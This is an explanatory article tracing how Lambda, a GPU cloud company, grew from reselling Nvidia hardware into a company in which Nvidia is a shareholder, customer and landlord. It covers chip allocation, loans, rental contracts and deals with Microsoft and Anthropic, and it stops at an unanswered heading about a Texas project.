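# Lambda and Nvidia: how a chip supplier became its customer's partner, investor and tenant

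## 2012 to 2024: Lambda buys, resells and rents out Nvidia hardware

Lambda, formerly Lambda Labs, is a US company that rents out computing power for building and running artificial intelligence. Nvidia, a chip designer based in California, supplies its graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first used to draw images in video games. GPUs also suit neural networks, because both jobs consist of many small calculations that can run at the same time, and most AI models now train and run on them. Since 2025 Nvidia has also owned shares in Lambda and, according to press reports, has agreed to rent chips from it.

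It takes several companies to get from a chip design to a working AI model. Nvidia designs the GPU, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures it, and firms such as Dell and Supermicro build it into servers. A cloud company buys the servers, houses them in a data centre with power, cooling and fast networking, and rents them by the hour or the year to AI developers, who may never handle the hardware. The largest general cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers, and they also design their own AI chips. Neoclouds, including Lambda and its larger rival CoreWeave, mainly rent out GPUs for AI.

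Lambda was still private in August 2026, when *Lambda is raising up to $3bn before an IPO* (Dina, 2026) reported that it was seeking money ahead of a stock-market listing in 2027. Private companies do not have to publish the accounts and contracts that listed companies must, so much of the information about Lambda's history comes from its own announcements and from press reports citing unnamed people.

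### From a photo app to a GPU cloud

The brothers Stephen and Michael Balaban founded Lambda in 2012, according to the company, or in 2013, according to The Next Platform, which interviewed them. Its first product was software that let developers add face recognition to apps for Google Glass, a pair of computerised glasses, according to the research firm Sacra. An image editor called Dreamscope followed, Stephen Balaban told VentureBeat.

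Lambda moved into hardware to cut its cloud computing bill. In 2015 the brothers launched an app that redrew selfies in the style of famous painters, and they ran it on a single GPU server rented from Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). At one point 30,000 people a day were signing up. The AWS bill reached $40,000 a month, and the company expected to run out of money within two or three months. Michael Balaban told The Next Platform that they could build the same capacity for $60,000, so the machines would pay for themselves in six weeks. A friend whose mansion had a good power supply let them put the servers there, and the AWS bill fell by 95 per cent.

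By early 2017, Lambda had concluded that other AI teams had the same problem and that selling machines was a better business than the app. It released workstations and servers that year and formally announced its GPU cloud in 2018. Universities were early customers. Lambda closed the hardware business in August 2025 because GPUs had become too scarce and valuable to sell outright, according to Asplund (2026) in *No side quests for Lambda*.

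Lambda used Nvidia GPUs throughout, partly for their speed but probably more for their software. Researchers wrote their models in frameworks such as TensorFlow and Caffe, which used CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs, to do the heavy arithmetic. CUDA ran only on Nvidia chips, so a machine with another maker's GPU might have had good specifications and still failed to run a customer's code. To spare customers this trouble, Lambda shipped its machines with Lambda Stack, a bundle of the frameworks, CUDA and the right drivers, already working together. It was less particular about the other parts, and used processors from both Intel and AMD.

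Lambda also competed in a small way with Nvidia, which sold the GPUs used in both companies' systems. The Balabans told The Next Platform that a rack of Lambda's Echelon cluster, with 40 GPUs, cost about $650,000, while a comparable rack of Nvidia's DGX systems might cost $1.2 million. Lambda later resold DGX systems too.

### What an Nvidia Cloud Partner builds and gets

Nvidia runs a partner network for companies that sell or build on its products. Cloud companies admitted to the network can become Nvidia Cloud Partners, which Nvidia defines as AI cloud providers whose infrastructure is "purpose-built for modern AI workloads at production scale".

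In practice, partners build to a reference architecture that Nvidia published for them. It specifies Nvidia's GPUs, networking equipment, data-processing units (chips that handle network and storage traffic) and software for managing clusters and running models, along with storage from suppliers that Nvidia has certified. A cloud that follows the design closely therefore buys much of the data centre's contents from Nvidia. In return, it gets a design that Nvidia has already tuned and tested, and Nvidia's specialists help install the cluster and fix problems.

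In October 2024 Nvidia added a higher tier, the "Reference Platform" label, for selected partners that run large clusters built in coordination with it. Another label, Exemplar Cloud, certifies performance, and Sacra reports that Lambda holds it. Nvidia (2026) sets stricter requirements for partners that want to supply computing capacity to Nvidia itself. They must come within 5 per cent of its performance target on every block of machines they hand over and respond to a critical outage within 15 minutes.

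Neither the programme's own page nor the reference architecture guarantees partners any quantity of chips, a delivery date or a place in the queue. Nvidia does reward volume in the wider network by granting its "Preferred" level, with unspecified "special benefits", to partners that meet goals for training and revenue. The highest level is "Elite", which CoreWeave was the first cloud company to reach for computing.

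Lambda has repeatedly won prizes from the network. Lambda (2022) announced that it was a Solutions Integration Partner of the Year for 2021, for the second year running. It counted its 2023 award as the third in a row and its 2024 award as the fourth, and in 2025 it won the healthcare category for the Americas. Nvidia confirms the 2024 prize, one of 14 that year in the Americas, and cited Lambda's dedication to providing complete AI systems built on Nvidia's hardware and software. Other winners included Deloitte and the reseller CDW. The prizes are for getting Nvidia's products into use and are weak evidence of special treatment in supply.

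### Was Lambda early, and did it have priority?

Nvidia's allocation of scarce chips (which buyers get them, how many and when) became critical in 2023. ChatGPT had set off a rush for the H100, the main data-centre GPU of Nvidia's Hopper generation, and TSMC could not keep up. Sacra traces the bottleneck to advanced packaging, a late manufacturing step that joins a GPU to its memory.

The supply of GPUs limited how much revenue a company like Lambda could earn. Sacra estimates that one version of the H100 costs roughly $30,000 and that Lambda could earn about $17,000 a year by renting it out at $2.49 an hour. At that rate, Lambda would recover the purchase price in about 21 months, not counting electricity, staff and interest. A three-month delivery delay costs Lambda more than $4,000 in lost rent per card, and the customer goes to whichever cloud provider has stock.

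Several publications state that Nvidia favoured Lambda, though none cites a contract. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, wrote in 2023 that Nvidia had given Lambda and CoreWeave "preferential supplies" of H100s. It noted that, unlike Microsoft, Amazon and Google, neither was trying to develop its own AI chips. Contrary Research writes that Lambda "secured priority allocation during chip shortages", and Asplund writes of "priority GPU access".

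Launch dates are a partial check. Most of the dates below come from the companies' own notices, including Nvidia (2023) and AWS (2023). CoreWeave's January date is from insideHPC's *CoreWeave Announces NovelAI among First with NVIDIA HGX H100 GPUs Online* (2023), which carried the company's release. Google's is from an analyst's note, Futurum Group's *Google Cloud Set to Launch NVIDIA-Powered A3 GPU Virtual Machines*.

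| Date | Cloud | H100 offer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | CoreWeave | Plug-in (PCIe) version | insideHPC |
| 21 March 2023 | CoreWeave, Cirrascale | Generally available | Nvidia |
| 21 March 2023 | Microsoft, Oracle | Private preview (Microsoft), limited availability (Oracle) | Nvidia |
| 21 March 2023 | Lambda | Plan to launch in early April | Lambda |
| 10 May 2023 | Lambda | Plug-in version, one GPU at a time | Lambda |
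| 26 July 2023 | Amazon | Eight-GPU machines, generally available | AWS |
| 2 August 2023 | Lambda | Eight-GPU machines | Lambda |
| September 2023 | Google | General availability due | Futurum Group |

The plug-in version of the H100 fits an ordinary server slot. The SXM version sits on a board where eight GPUs exchange data at high speed, which training a large model requires. Lambda was offering the plug-in card to the public by 10 May, well before Amazon had any H100 generally available. But Amazon was a week ahead of Lambda with the eight-GPU machine, and CoreWeave was more than four months ahead.

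So Lambda's description of itself as "one of the first to market" is fair, provided it means one of several. The launch dates do not show who got chips first, because a public launch can come long after delivery, and the big clouds served favoured customers before launching publicly. In March 2023 Nvidia described Stability AI, an image-model company, as an early-access H100 customer on AWS. However, Data Center Dynamics noted that hyperscalers had struggled to get Nvidia's latest GPUs, which is consistent with the account that Nvidia steered some supply towards smaller clouds.

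A contractual priority would oblige Nvidia to deliver a stated number of chips by a stated date, ahead of other buyers, with a remedy if it failed. Nothing public shows that Lambda had one, and its staff did not talk as if it did. Late in 2022 mitesh, writing for Lambda's cloud team on the forum of fast.ai, a deep-learning course, expected H100s in the first quarter of 2023 and apologised for being vague because Lambda was "at mercy of GPU supply chain". The date then slipped to early April, and the launch post did not appear until May, with a warning that capacity was limited. Lambda credited its place among the first to its "collaboration with NVIDIA", which could have rested on goodwill without a guarantee. Most likely, Nvidia chose to favour Lambda, at least over the hyperscalers, and could have stopped at any time.

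Public claims about the chips that followed are mostly about future plans. In November 2023, Nvidia's press release on the H200, a Hopper chip with more memory, listed Lambda, CoreWeave and the hyperscalers among the clouds expected to offer it the next year. Nvidia's legal notice classes that list as a forward-looking statement. In March 2024, Nvidia unveiled its next generation, Blackwell, and Lambda announced that it "will be one of the first" cloud partners to deploy the new chips. Plushcap, which summarises company blogs, lists them as the GB200, B200 and B100. Such an announcement is easy to make and is not evidence that Nvidia had set aside any chips for Lambda.

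### The $500 million loan of April 2024

In April 2024 Lambda announced a loan facility of up to $500 million to buy more Nvidia GPUs. Macquarie, an Australian financial group, led the lending, and Industrial Development Funding, a US investment adviser, took part. Latham & Watkins (2024), Macquarie's law firm on the deal, confirms the facility's size and lead lender. Neither announcement lists Nvidia as a lender or guarantor.

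The GPUs and the rent they earned secured the loan. Lambda called the structure a "special purpose GPU financing vehicle". In such deals, a separate company usually owns the chips and owes the debt. Customers' payments go first to interest and repayments. If the payments fall short, the lenders can seize and sell the chips, but they normally have little or no claim on the parent company's other property. Lambda did not disclose the interest rate, the repayment period or the share of each chip's price that the lenders would cover.

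The share of the price that lenders cover determines how many chips Lambda can buy with its shareholders' money. If lenders cover three-quarters, $100 million of Lambda's own money buys $400 million of chips instead of $100 million. The 2024 facility was larger than all the equity Lambda had raised up to then, which was about $383 million. That figure comes from February 2025, when Lambda put its total equity raised at $863 million, including a new round of $480 million.

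Lambda's chief operating officer, Mitesh Agrawal, spoke of funding "tens of thousands of NVIDIA GPUs". At Sacra's figure of $30,000 per card, $500 million would buy fewer than 17,000, even with nothing spent on servers and networking, so he was presumably also counting other money or cheaper chips.

This loan was unusual because it financed on-demand rental, where customers can leave at any time. A lender against GPUs would normally want a customer bound by a long contract, and Lambda itself had required at least three years for private clusters when it first offered H100s. Lambda pointed to more than 100,000 sign-ups as proof of demand. In July 2024 it began to offer clusters of 16 to 512 H100s with a minimum reservation of two weeks. The lenders were betting that rents would stay high enough for long enough to repay the loan, even though each new generation of Nvidia chips makes the older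 ones worth less.

### Nvidia held no shares before 2025

Nvidia nearly invested in Lambda in 2023, although some coverage treats it as a backer from the start of the AI boom. On 18 July 2023 The Information, citing people familiar with the situation, reported that Nvidia was close to taking a stake in Lambda in a round that could raise $300 million. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia could invest in AI cloud operator Lambda at $1B valuation* (2023) repeated the terms the same day. Nvidia had already taken a similar stake in CoreWeave.

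The deal did not happen in that form. The Information later reported, as relayed by Data Center Dynamics, that the film producer and investor Thomas Tull planned to lead the round and that Nvidia was no longer expected to take part. No reason was given. Lambda closed a $320 million round in February 2024 at a valuation of $1.5 billion.

The best evidence on whether Nvidia already held shares in Lambda is Lambda's announcement of its next funding round, in February 2025. Lambda listed Nvidia among the "new investors" and named its existing investors separately. A share register would be conclusive, but a company has no obvious reason to call an existing shareholder new. Any favour Nvidia showed Lambda over the H100 in 2023 therefore appears to have gone to a customer in which it held no stake.

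## 2025: Nvidia buys shares in Lambda and agrees to rent chips from it

Nvidia became a shareholder in Lambda in February 2025, when Lambda raised $480 million in its Series D funding round. Andra Capital, an investment firm, led the round with SGW, the family office of the early Google investor Scott Hassan. Other new investors included the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the fund manager ARK Invest and In-Q-Tel, which invests on behalf of US intelligence agencies. The server makers Supermicro, Pegatron, Wistron and Wiwynn also invested. Like Nvidia, they stood to gain if Lambda spent the money on hardware.

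### How much of Lambda Nvidia owns

Neither company has disclosed the size of Nvidia's stake, but the price of the round gives a rough limit. Lambda did not publish a valuation. Unnamed sources told Reuters that it was $2.5 billion "post-money", or including the new cash, according to DealStreetAsia's *AI cloud startup Lambda raises $480m from Nvidia, others*. At that price, the investors in the round together bought about 19 per cent of the company. Lambda named 16 of them and Nvidia did not lead the round, so Nvidia probably got a small part of that. It could hold more if it also bought shares from earlier investors or staff, though there is no sign that it did.

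In November 2025 Lambda raised over $1.5 billion more in its Series E. Lambda (2025) said that TWG Global, a holding company run by Thomas Tull and Mark Walter, led the round, and that Tull's US Innovative Technology Fund and "several existing investors" also took part. The fund had led Lambda's $320 million round in 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI cloud operator Lambda raises $1.5B+ to build data centers* (2025).

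Nvidia most likely did not invest in the November round, the Series E, but no public source confirms this. It was already an investor in Lambda, so it could be one of the round's unnamed investors, and some later coverage says it took part. 中财网's *AI云新贵Lambda洽谈30亿融资 估值将达120亿备战IPO* (2026), a Chinese news item, lists Nvidia, ARK Invest and Karpathy as participants in November, but all three are on Lambda's February list, and the item has probably confused the two rounds. 信報's *輝達投資雲端初創Lambda擬籌40億美元 估值145億美元*, a Hong Kong story based on reporting by The Wall Street Journal, places Nvidia in the Series D and mentions only TWG Global in the Series E. Lambda had also advertised Nvidia's name in February and had little reason to leave it out nine months later.

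If Nvidia did stay out of the November round, its percentage of Lambda shrank. Forge's *Lambda Upcoming IPO* (2026) puts the Series E valuation at $5.9 billion, which Sacra says includes the new money. The November buyers therefore got about a quarter of the company, and a shareholder who bought nothing kept about three-quarters of its earlier percentage. That shareholder's stake still gained value, because Lambda was worth about $4.4 billion before the new cash came in, roughly 75 per cent more than its $2.5 billion in February.

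Nvidia's rights as a minority shareholder in Lambda depend on the terms it negotiated, which are not public. Investors in rounds like these usually get preferred shares, which pay out before the founders' and employees' shares if the company is sold at a low price. Some also get regular financial statements, the right to buy into later rounds, a board seat or a veto over a sale, and lead investors tend to get the most. A small shareholder cannot outvote the other owners, but Nvidia hardly needs votes to influence Lambda, because Lambda runs only Nvidia chips and Nvidia decides how many it gets.

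### Two rental contracts worth $1.5 billion

In early September 2025 The Information reported that Nvidia had agreed that summer to rent 10,000 of its own AI chips from Lambda for $1.3 billion over four years. A separate $200 million contract covered 8,000 more Nvidia chips over an unspecified period. The Information cited one unnamed person "with direct knowledge of the deals" and reported that Nvidia became Lambda's biggest customer through the contracts.

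Neither company has publicly confirmed the contracts or their terms. The chip model, the data centres, the starting dates and any cancellation rights remain unknown. Deep News' *NVIDIA Invests $1.5 Billion to Rent GPU Servers* (2025), an item on a brokerage's news feed, offers second-hand leads, apparently from the rest of The Information's story. It reports that the larger contract is code-named "Project Comet" and that Nvidia's accounting for the rentals is unclear.

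### Chips or servers?

Press accounts disagree about whether Nvidia is renting chips or servers. The Information and the wire summary on TipRanks wrote of chips, while Deep News and RCR Wireless' *Nvidia strikes $1.5B deal to lease back GPUs from Lambda* wrote of 10,000 and 8,000 "GPU servers". A standard AI server holds eight GPUs, so if the deal is for servers, Nvidia would get 144,000 GPUs rather than 18,000 for the same money.

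The price can show whether a unit is one GPU or a server with eight. Renting 10,000 units without a break for four years, or 35,040 hours, comes to about 350 million unit-hours. At $1.3 billion, the rent is $3.71 per GPU-hour if each unit is one GPU, and $0.46 if each is a server.

| | If a unit is one chip | If a unit is an eight-GPU server |
|---|---|---|
| Rent per GPU-hour, $1.3 billion contract | $3.71 | $0.46 |
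| Rent per GPU over four years, $1.3 billion contract | $130,000 | $16,250 |
| GPUs in both contracts | 18,000 | 144,000 |
| Power needed, at about 2 kilowatts per GPU | about 36 megawatts | about 280 megawatts |

For comparison, Sacra lists hourly prices for the plug-in version of the H100 of roughly $2.49 at Lambda and $4.25 at CoreWeave. The prices are undated, and long contracts normally cost less per hour than renting on demand. Even so, $3.71 is within the normal range, and $0.46 is far below it. At $0.46, Lambda would collect $16,250 per GPU over four years, about half of an H100's estimated price of $30,000, and it would still have to pay for electricity, buildings and interest. Some Blackwell servers have only four GPUs, but even then the rent would be just $0.93 an hour.

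Lambda's power capacity also supports "chips", which is almost certainly the right word. Sacra reports that a rack of 72 GB300 GPUs, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, receives 142 kilowatts, or about 2 kilowatts per GPU. At that rate, 144,000 GPUs would need about 280 megawatts. Deep News puts Lambda's entire computing capacity in the second quarter of 2025 at 47 megawatts. Older chips draw less power, but the difference is too small to close that gap. *Lambda is borrowing $917m to buy chips from its investor* (Dina, 2026) repeated the "servers" figure nearly a year later.

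The hourly rent under the $200 million contract is harder to work out because nobody has reported the contract's length. It covers 8,000 chips, which comes to $25,000 per chip. Over four years, that is $0.71 an hour, which would be very cheap. Over one year, it is $2.85, close to an ordinary H100 rent. Nasir, in *Nvidia signs $1.5 billion deal with cloud startup Lambda*, guesses that the chips are older or lower-end models, but a shorter contract would explain the low total just as well.

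### Why "leaseback" can mislead

Most coverage says Nvidia is leasing its chips "back". In a true sale and leaseback, an owner raises money by selling an asset and then renting it from the buyer. An airline, for example, might sell a jet to a leasing company and keep flying it. Under US accounting rules, a seller that keeps control of the asset may have to record the deal as a loan rather than a sale.

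Lambda's contracts may work quite differently. Nvidia would rent a running service, at a price that covers the servers, network, power and staff. Nvidia designed the chips and presumably sold them at some point, but this alone does not make the contract a leaseback in the usual sense.

The reports do not establish which chips Nvidia will use. The Information's phrase, "its own AI chips", could mean any chips that Nvidia makes. Nasir writes that Lambda had already bought the servers from Nvidia, but he cites only The Information's report. There is some evidence that Lambda bought at least part of the hardware specifically to rent to Nvidia. Dina, citing Bloomberg, reports that a loan in August 2026 was to pay for GPUs and other equipment "as part of a contract with Nvidia". In Dina's account, Bloomberg's source did not identify the contract, but if it is one of the 2025 rental contracts, Lambda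 was still buying the chips a year after it had agreed to rent them out.

The price is only weak evidence of which chip model Nvidia is renting. At $3.71 an hour, the rent is well above Lambda's H100 price, even though a customer who commits for four years would expect a discount. The chips could be Blackwells, which are newer and more expensive, or Nvidia could have agreed to pay more than the market rate. Lambda was buying Blackwell chips that summer, and in August 2025 it announced a $275 million credit facility, led by the bank J.P. Morgan, partly to expand its fleet of them.

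### What the rent adds to Lambda's revenue

The $1.3 billion contract averages $325 million a year. Its size relative to Lambda's 2025 revenue depends on the source. Forge, citing The Information, reports revenue of more than $520 million and a loss of around $175 million for the twelve months to September 2025. Sacra estimates revenue of about $700 million for the calendar year, up from about $425 million in 2024.

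Sacra's estimate of $700 million in revenue for 2025 looks too high, because it does not fit the other figures on the same page. Lambda took in just over $250 million in the first half of the year, including about $140 million in the second quarter. By December its revenue was running at about $760 million a year, or $190 million a quarter. To reach $700 million, it would have needed about $260 million in the third quarter, nearly double the quarter before, followed by a sharp fall in the fourth. A total of $550 million to $600 million is more plausible.

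On that range, a full year's rent from Nvidia equals more than half of Lambda's 2025 revenue, or 46 per cent using Sacra's figure of $700 million. Nvidia did not necessarily supply that share of the year's revenue, because Lambda signed the contract halfway through the year and can count the rent only as it provides the chips. A fairer comparison is with the revenue Lambda expected once the contract was running. According to Deep News, Lambda projected cloud revenue of over $1 billion for 2026, and Nvidia's $325 million would be up to a third of that.

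Lambda already depended on a few large customers. Deep News reports that Amazon and Microsoft together provided nearly half of its cloud revenue of about $114 million in the second quarter of 2025. They mostly used the servers for their own work rather than reselling them to their cloud customers. At that pace they would have paid Lambda roughly $220 million in a year, less than the value of the larger Nvidia contract alone. Most of Lambda's earlier contracts had been smaller and shorter.

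Nvidia may not have remained Lambda's biggest customer for long. In January 2026 The Information described Lambda as a company "whose biggest customer was recently Nvidia itself". By then Lambda had announced a multibillion-dollar contract with Microsoft.

### Why Nvidia would rent from Lambda

The best-supported explanation is that Nvidia needed the computing power. Deep News cites a source who said that Nvidia's own researchers would use the machines. Nvidia's staff use rented servers to design new chips and develop AI models, according to *Nvidia scales back DGX Cloud business, shifts focus to internal use* (2025). Nvidia can also easily afford the rent. It spent $4.3 billion on research and development in the three months to July 2025, according to its *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2025), filed with the US securities regulator. The larger Lambda contract costs about $81 million a quarter,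 less than 2 per cent of that spending.

Deep News also reported that Lambda's executives described Project Comet's purpose slightly differently. They said it would support DGX Cloud, a service through which Nvidia rents GPUs from cloud companies and sublets them to businesses that develop AI. Nvidia's researchers use the service too.

In practice the two purposes may be nearly the same. About a week after the news of the contracts, Gardizy's *Nvidia Steps Back From Cloud Effort to Compete with AWS* reported that Nvidia was trying less hard to sell DGX Cloud to businesses and planned to use it mainly itself. The Decoder's summary of that report adds that outside demand had stayed low, partly because Nvidia charged more than ordinary clouds. Nvidia denied any change of strategy, and its executive Alexis Black Bjorlin said that DGX Cloud was fully booked and would keep growing, though Nvidia's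 own staff could have made most of the bookings. A later reorganisation also supports Gardizy's account. Nvidia moved DGX Cloud into its core engineering group and turned it towards internal research, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly backs away from its effort*, which also relies on The Information.

Nvidia may also have rented the chips because it was short of places to run them, which a cloud company has ready. This is more likely than RCR Wireless's explanation, that chips were so scarce that even Nvidia had to rent its own. That is hard to believe as stated, because Nvidia decides who gets its chips and could have kept some.

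The last proposed motive is that Nvidia wanted to help Lambda before Lambda sold shares to the public. The timing fits, since The Information reported that Lambda had hired Morgan Stanley, J.P. Morgan and Citi to prepare a listing as early as the first half of 2026. A big, long contract makes a company easier to list. The Information's columnist Martin Peers argued that Nvidia gained both as a shareholder in Lambda and as the seller of the chips Lambda rents out. Critics call such arrangements circular financing.

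Nvidia also had reasons to want Lambda to do well. Its largest customers, the hyperscalers, have their own chips that compete with Nvidia's. According to Deep News, Lambda signed a one-year deal with the image-generation company Midjourney and helped move its code from Google's hardware to Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. Lambda's executives said such switches had raised the company's standing with Nvidia.

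This evidence shows that Nvidia benefits from Lambda's success, but not that it rented the chips for that reason. An inflated price would be better evidence, but no one can tell whether $3.71 an hour is inflated without knowing the model of chip. Nvidia's other rentals suggest an ordinary business need. In May 2024, before it owned any part of Lambda, it had already committed to spend at least $9 billion on cloud services over several years, Data Center Dynamics reported. It spent around $13 billion renting its own chips from Amazon and other major clouds, according to The Decoder, and those companies needed no help with a stock-market listing. Lambda's $1.5 billion was a small part of Nvidia's cloud agreements, which stood at $29 billion by August 2026, according to GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings*.

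Nvidia probably wanted the capacity and had several suppliers to choose from, and its interest in Lambda's success may have influenced its choice. The choice mattered far more to Lambda. Deep News reports that CoreWeave signed nearly identical agreements with Nvidia early in its growth, and that they helped it borrow. A lender that might hesitate to lend to a loss-making startup can rely instead on the promise of a customer as rich as Nvidia to pay for four years.

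## 2026: Lambda borrows against its contracts and signs larger customers

Lambda borrowed far more in 2026 than in earlier years, and relied increasingly on its customers' credit instead of its own. Its first loan of the year, a $1 billion credit facility announced in May, was still conventional. Davis Polk's *Lambda $1 billion senior secured credit facility*, a notice from Lambda's law firm, describes an amendment that added $727.5 million to an existing facility. The addition consisted of a $100 million term loan, $300 million that Lambda could draw later and $327.5 million of revolving credit, which it can repay and borrow again. The other $272.5 million is probably what remained of the $275 million facility that J.P. Morgan led in August 2025.

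Lambda could spend the May loan on GPUs or general operations, and the lenders depend on the company as a whole to repay them.

### How the $926 million loan works

The loan Lambda closed on 27 August 2026 depends on a single customer. According to Lambda (2026), the borrower is a special-purpose company, a structure Lambda had also used in 2024. It borrows $926 million, buys GPU servers and related equipment, and rents them to one "investment-grade offtaker", a financially strong customer that has already committed to pay. The rent covers the interest and repays the loan in stages, in full by 31 December 2030. The servers and the rent secure the loan.

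The interest rate is 3 percentage points above SOFR, a US benchmark based on what banks and funds pay to borrow cash overnight against government bonds. If SOFR were 4 per cent, Lambda would pay 7 per cent, or about $5.4 million in the first month. Repaying the loan in equal monthly amounts would add roughly $18 million a month. The lenders bought the debt at a small discount, so Lambda received about $921 million.

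Repaying in stages protects the lenders against falling chip prices. A term loan B like this one is sold to investment funds and usually leaves most of the debt to be repaid on the last day. On those terms, Lambda would have had to find new lenders at the end willing to accept four-year-old chips as security.

Investors ordered nearly $2 billion of the loan before the deadline, more than Lambda was selling, Dina reported, citing Bloomberg. Lambda (2026) said in its earlier pricing announcement that demand had cut the margin over SOFR by 0.75 percentage points, which saves up to $7 million in the first year.

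Moody's, a credit-rating agency, gave the loan a Baa2 rating, the second-lowest of its ten investment-grade levels. Lambda, which was still losing money in 2025, would struggle to earn that on its own. But the special-purpose company owns the servers and collects the rent, so Lambda's other creditors should have no claim on either if Lambda fails. The lenders are mainly judging whether the customer will pay. They still need Lambda to keep the servers running, because customers don't normally have to pay for machines that don't work. That may be why the margin is higher than an established company with the same rating would usually pay.

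### Nvidia is probably the customer

Lambda has not named the customer, but Bloomberg's unnamed source linked the loan to a contract with Nvidia. Two weeks later Bloomberg reported a separate loan for chips that Microsoft would rent, so Bloomberg probably did not confuse the two customers.

The contract could be the larger of the 2025 rental contracts, under which Nvidia rents 10,000 chips for $1.3 billion over four years. Lambda matched the loan's repayments to the customer's payments, so the contract should run until about the end of 2030, as a four-year contract starting in late 2026 would. If Nvidia began paying much earlier, its payments would end before the loan was repaid.

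The amounts fit less well. At 7 per cent interest and with equal monthly repayments, the lenders would collect about $1.07 billion. That would leave $230 million of Nvidia's $1.3 billion for four years of electricity, space and staff, which is a thin margin for a loan with this rating. The smaller contract alone cannot be the match, because its $200 million of rent would not repay the loan. The larger 2025 contract is still the best candidate, but Nvidia may have expanded it or signed a new one.

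### The cluster in Quebec

Lambda may have installed the financed chips in Quebec. On 16 November 2026 it announced a cluster there with more than 10,000 GB300 GPUs (Rojas, 2026, *Lambda connects 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs with NVIDIA photonics switches*). Neither the cluster's customer nor its source of funding is public.

The link to the loan is an inference, based mainly on the name of one borrower, Lambda Cloud Canada Inc. Dina lists Lambda Compute II LLC as the other. The cluster's size also matches the 10,000 chips in Nvidia's contract, and the cluster was running less than three months after the loan closed. However, the campus has 142 megawatts of power, and 10,000 GB300s need only about 24, including cooling. Lambda has room there for several customers, and the Canadian company could have borrowed for any of them.

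The cluster was also a test of new Nvidia networking equipment. Data travels between racks as light, and conventional switches convert electrical signals to light in plug-in modules at the front panel. Nvidia's photonics switches make this conversion beside the switch chip, which shortens the electrical path from inches to millimetres, and they use a quarter as many lasers. A failed laser can break a link, and one broken link can stall thousands of GPUs during a training run.

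Lambda measured network delays 3.8 per cent shorter within a rack and 10.1 per cent shorter across a larger group of racks, with no change in the amount of data carried. The optical parts ran at a median of 36°C instead of 51°C. Nvidia published neither absolute delays nor test dates, as EconoTimes' *Lambda cuts network delays in AI cluster tests, Nvidia says* (2026) points out, so it is hard to tell how much time a customer would save. The companies call this the first large-scale use of the technology for production AI work, so Lambda gave Nvidia a public demonstration as well as a sale.

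### Nvidia is paid first and pays later

Part of the lenders' $921 million goes to Nvidia for chips, either directly or through a server maker. According to Nvidia's quarterly report for the three months to July 2026, buyers generally have to pay shortly after delivery, though some with investment-grade credit get between 90 days and a year. If Nvidia is the offtaker, it then pays rent on the same chips over several years, and the special-purpose company uses the rent to repay the lenders. Until they are repaid, the lenders bear the risk that the rent stops.

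Nvidia records the sale when the buyer takes control of the chips, and records the rent as a cost over the years it uses them. Its gross margin was about 75 per cent in the quarter to October 2026, according to secwatch.observer's summary of its filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). At that margin, it would book about $75 of gross profit on $100 of hardware at the time of sale. If Nvidia had put the same chips in its own data centre, it would have booked no sale and had to pay for the installation itself.

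US accounting rules limit how far a company can inflate its sales this way. When a seller also buys a service from its customer, it can treat the payment as an ordinary purchase only up to the service's fair value. Nvidia would have to subtract any rent above that value from its revenue.

Even if Lambda spent the whole $926 million on Nvidia products, that would be less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's $115.8 billion revenue in a single quarter. The sum is more than a year of Lambda's own revenue at the 2025 level.

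### Microsoft's contract supports another $1 billion of debt

Lambda announced its contract with Microsoft in November 2025, describing its value only as several billion dollars. The contract covers tens of thousands of Nvidia processors, according to 金融界's *Anthropic再签350亿美元算力大单* (2026), a Chinese news item based on Bloomberg's reporting.

In August 2026 Lambda raised about $1 billion of short-term private debt to buy Nvidia GPUs that Microsoft will rent. J.P. Morgan arranged the debt, according to *Lambda inks $1B private debt for Nvidia chip deal* (Stanciuc, 2026), which relays a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. The interest rate and repayment date are not public, and the chips could belong to the 2025 contract or a later one. As with the $926 million loan, the lenders are relying on a company financially much stronger than Lambda to keep paying. Microsoft gets the use of the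 chips without borrowing to buy them.

### Anthropic's $35 billion contract

Lambda's largest known contract is with Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. A source told Reuters at the end of August 2026 that Anthropic had agreed to pay $35 billion for computing power at a data centre in Nueces County, Texas, according to CNA's *Anthropic signs US$35 billion cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda, source says* (2026). The contract runs for six years, according to *Anthropic signs $35B computing deal with startup backed by Nvidia* (2026), an AFP story published by eNCA.

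Hut 8, a former bitcoin-mining company, is building the data centre for this deal, and Nvidia will lease it, eNCA reports, citing The Wall Street Journal. Lambda will pay Nvidia an undisclosed amount for access, install Nvidia's chips and rent the computing power to Anthropic. Nvidia owns shares in both Lambda and Anthropic. The arrangement let Lambda win the contract without finding or leasing a site itself, according to a Quartz report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Signs $35 Billion Cloud Deal With Nvidia-Backed Lambda* (2026).

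Reports disagree about the size of the project. Slashdot gives Bloomberg's figure of about 350 megawatts, while 정 (2026), in *앤트로픽, 美 데이터센터 47조원 계약…700㎿ 확보*, a Korean story based on The Wall Street Journal, gives 700 megawatts. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.1 after inking $35B cloud deal with Lambda*, estimates 350 to 437 megawatts by dividing the contract's value by the cost of building a data centre. That method is unreliable because six years of rent need not equal the building cost.

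Comparing rents is a better check. Anthropic also agreed to pay Nscale, a London-based cloud company, $45 billion over six years for 460 megawatts, or about $16 million per megawatt a year. The Lambda contract works out at nearly $17 million if it covers 350 megawatts and about $8 million if it covers 700. Nvidia's $1.3 billion contract with Lambda also comes to about $16 million, assuming 2 kilowatts per chip. So Anthropic's share is probably 350 megawatts, and 700 may be the figure for the whole campus.

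Anthropic would pay an average of $5.8 billion a year, about ten times Lambda's likely revenue in 2025. But Lambda first has to pay for the chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said 1 gigawatt of AI infrastructure would soon cost $80 billion to $100 billion, according to Deutscher. At that price, 350 megawatts would cost $28 billion to $35 billion, which is most or all of what Anthropic would pay. Lambda's bill should be lower because Hut 8 is providing the building, but it will still be many times the August loan.

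### Does Nvidia guarantee the Texas project?

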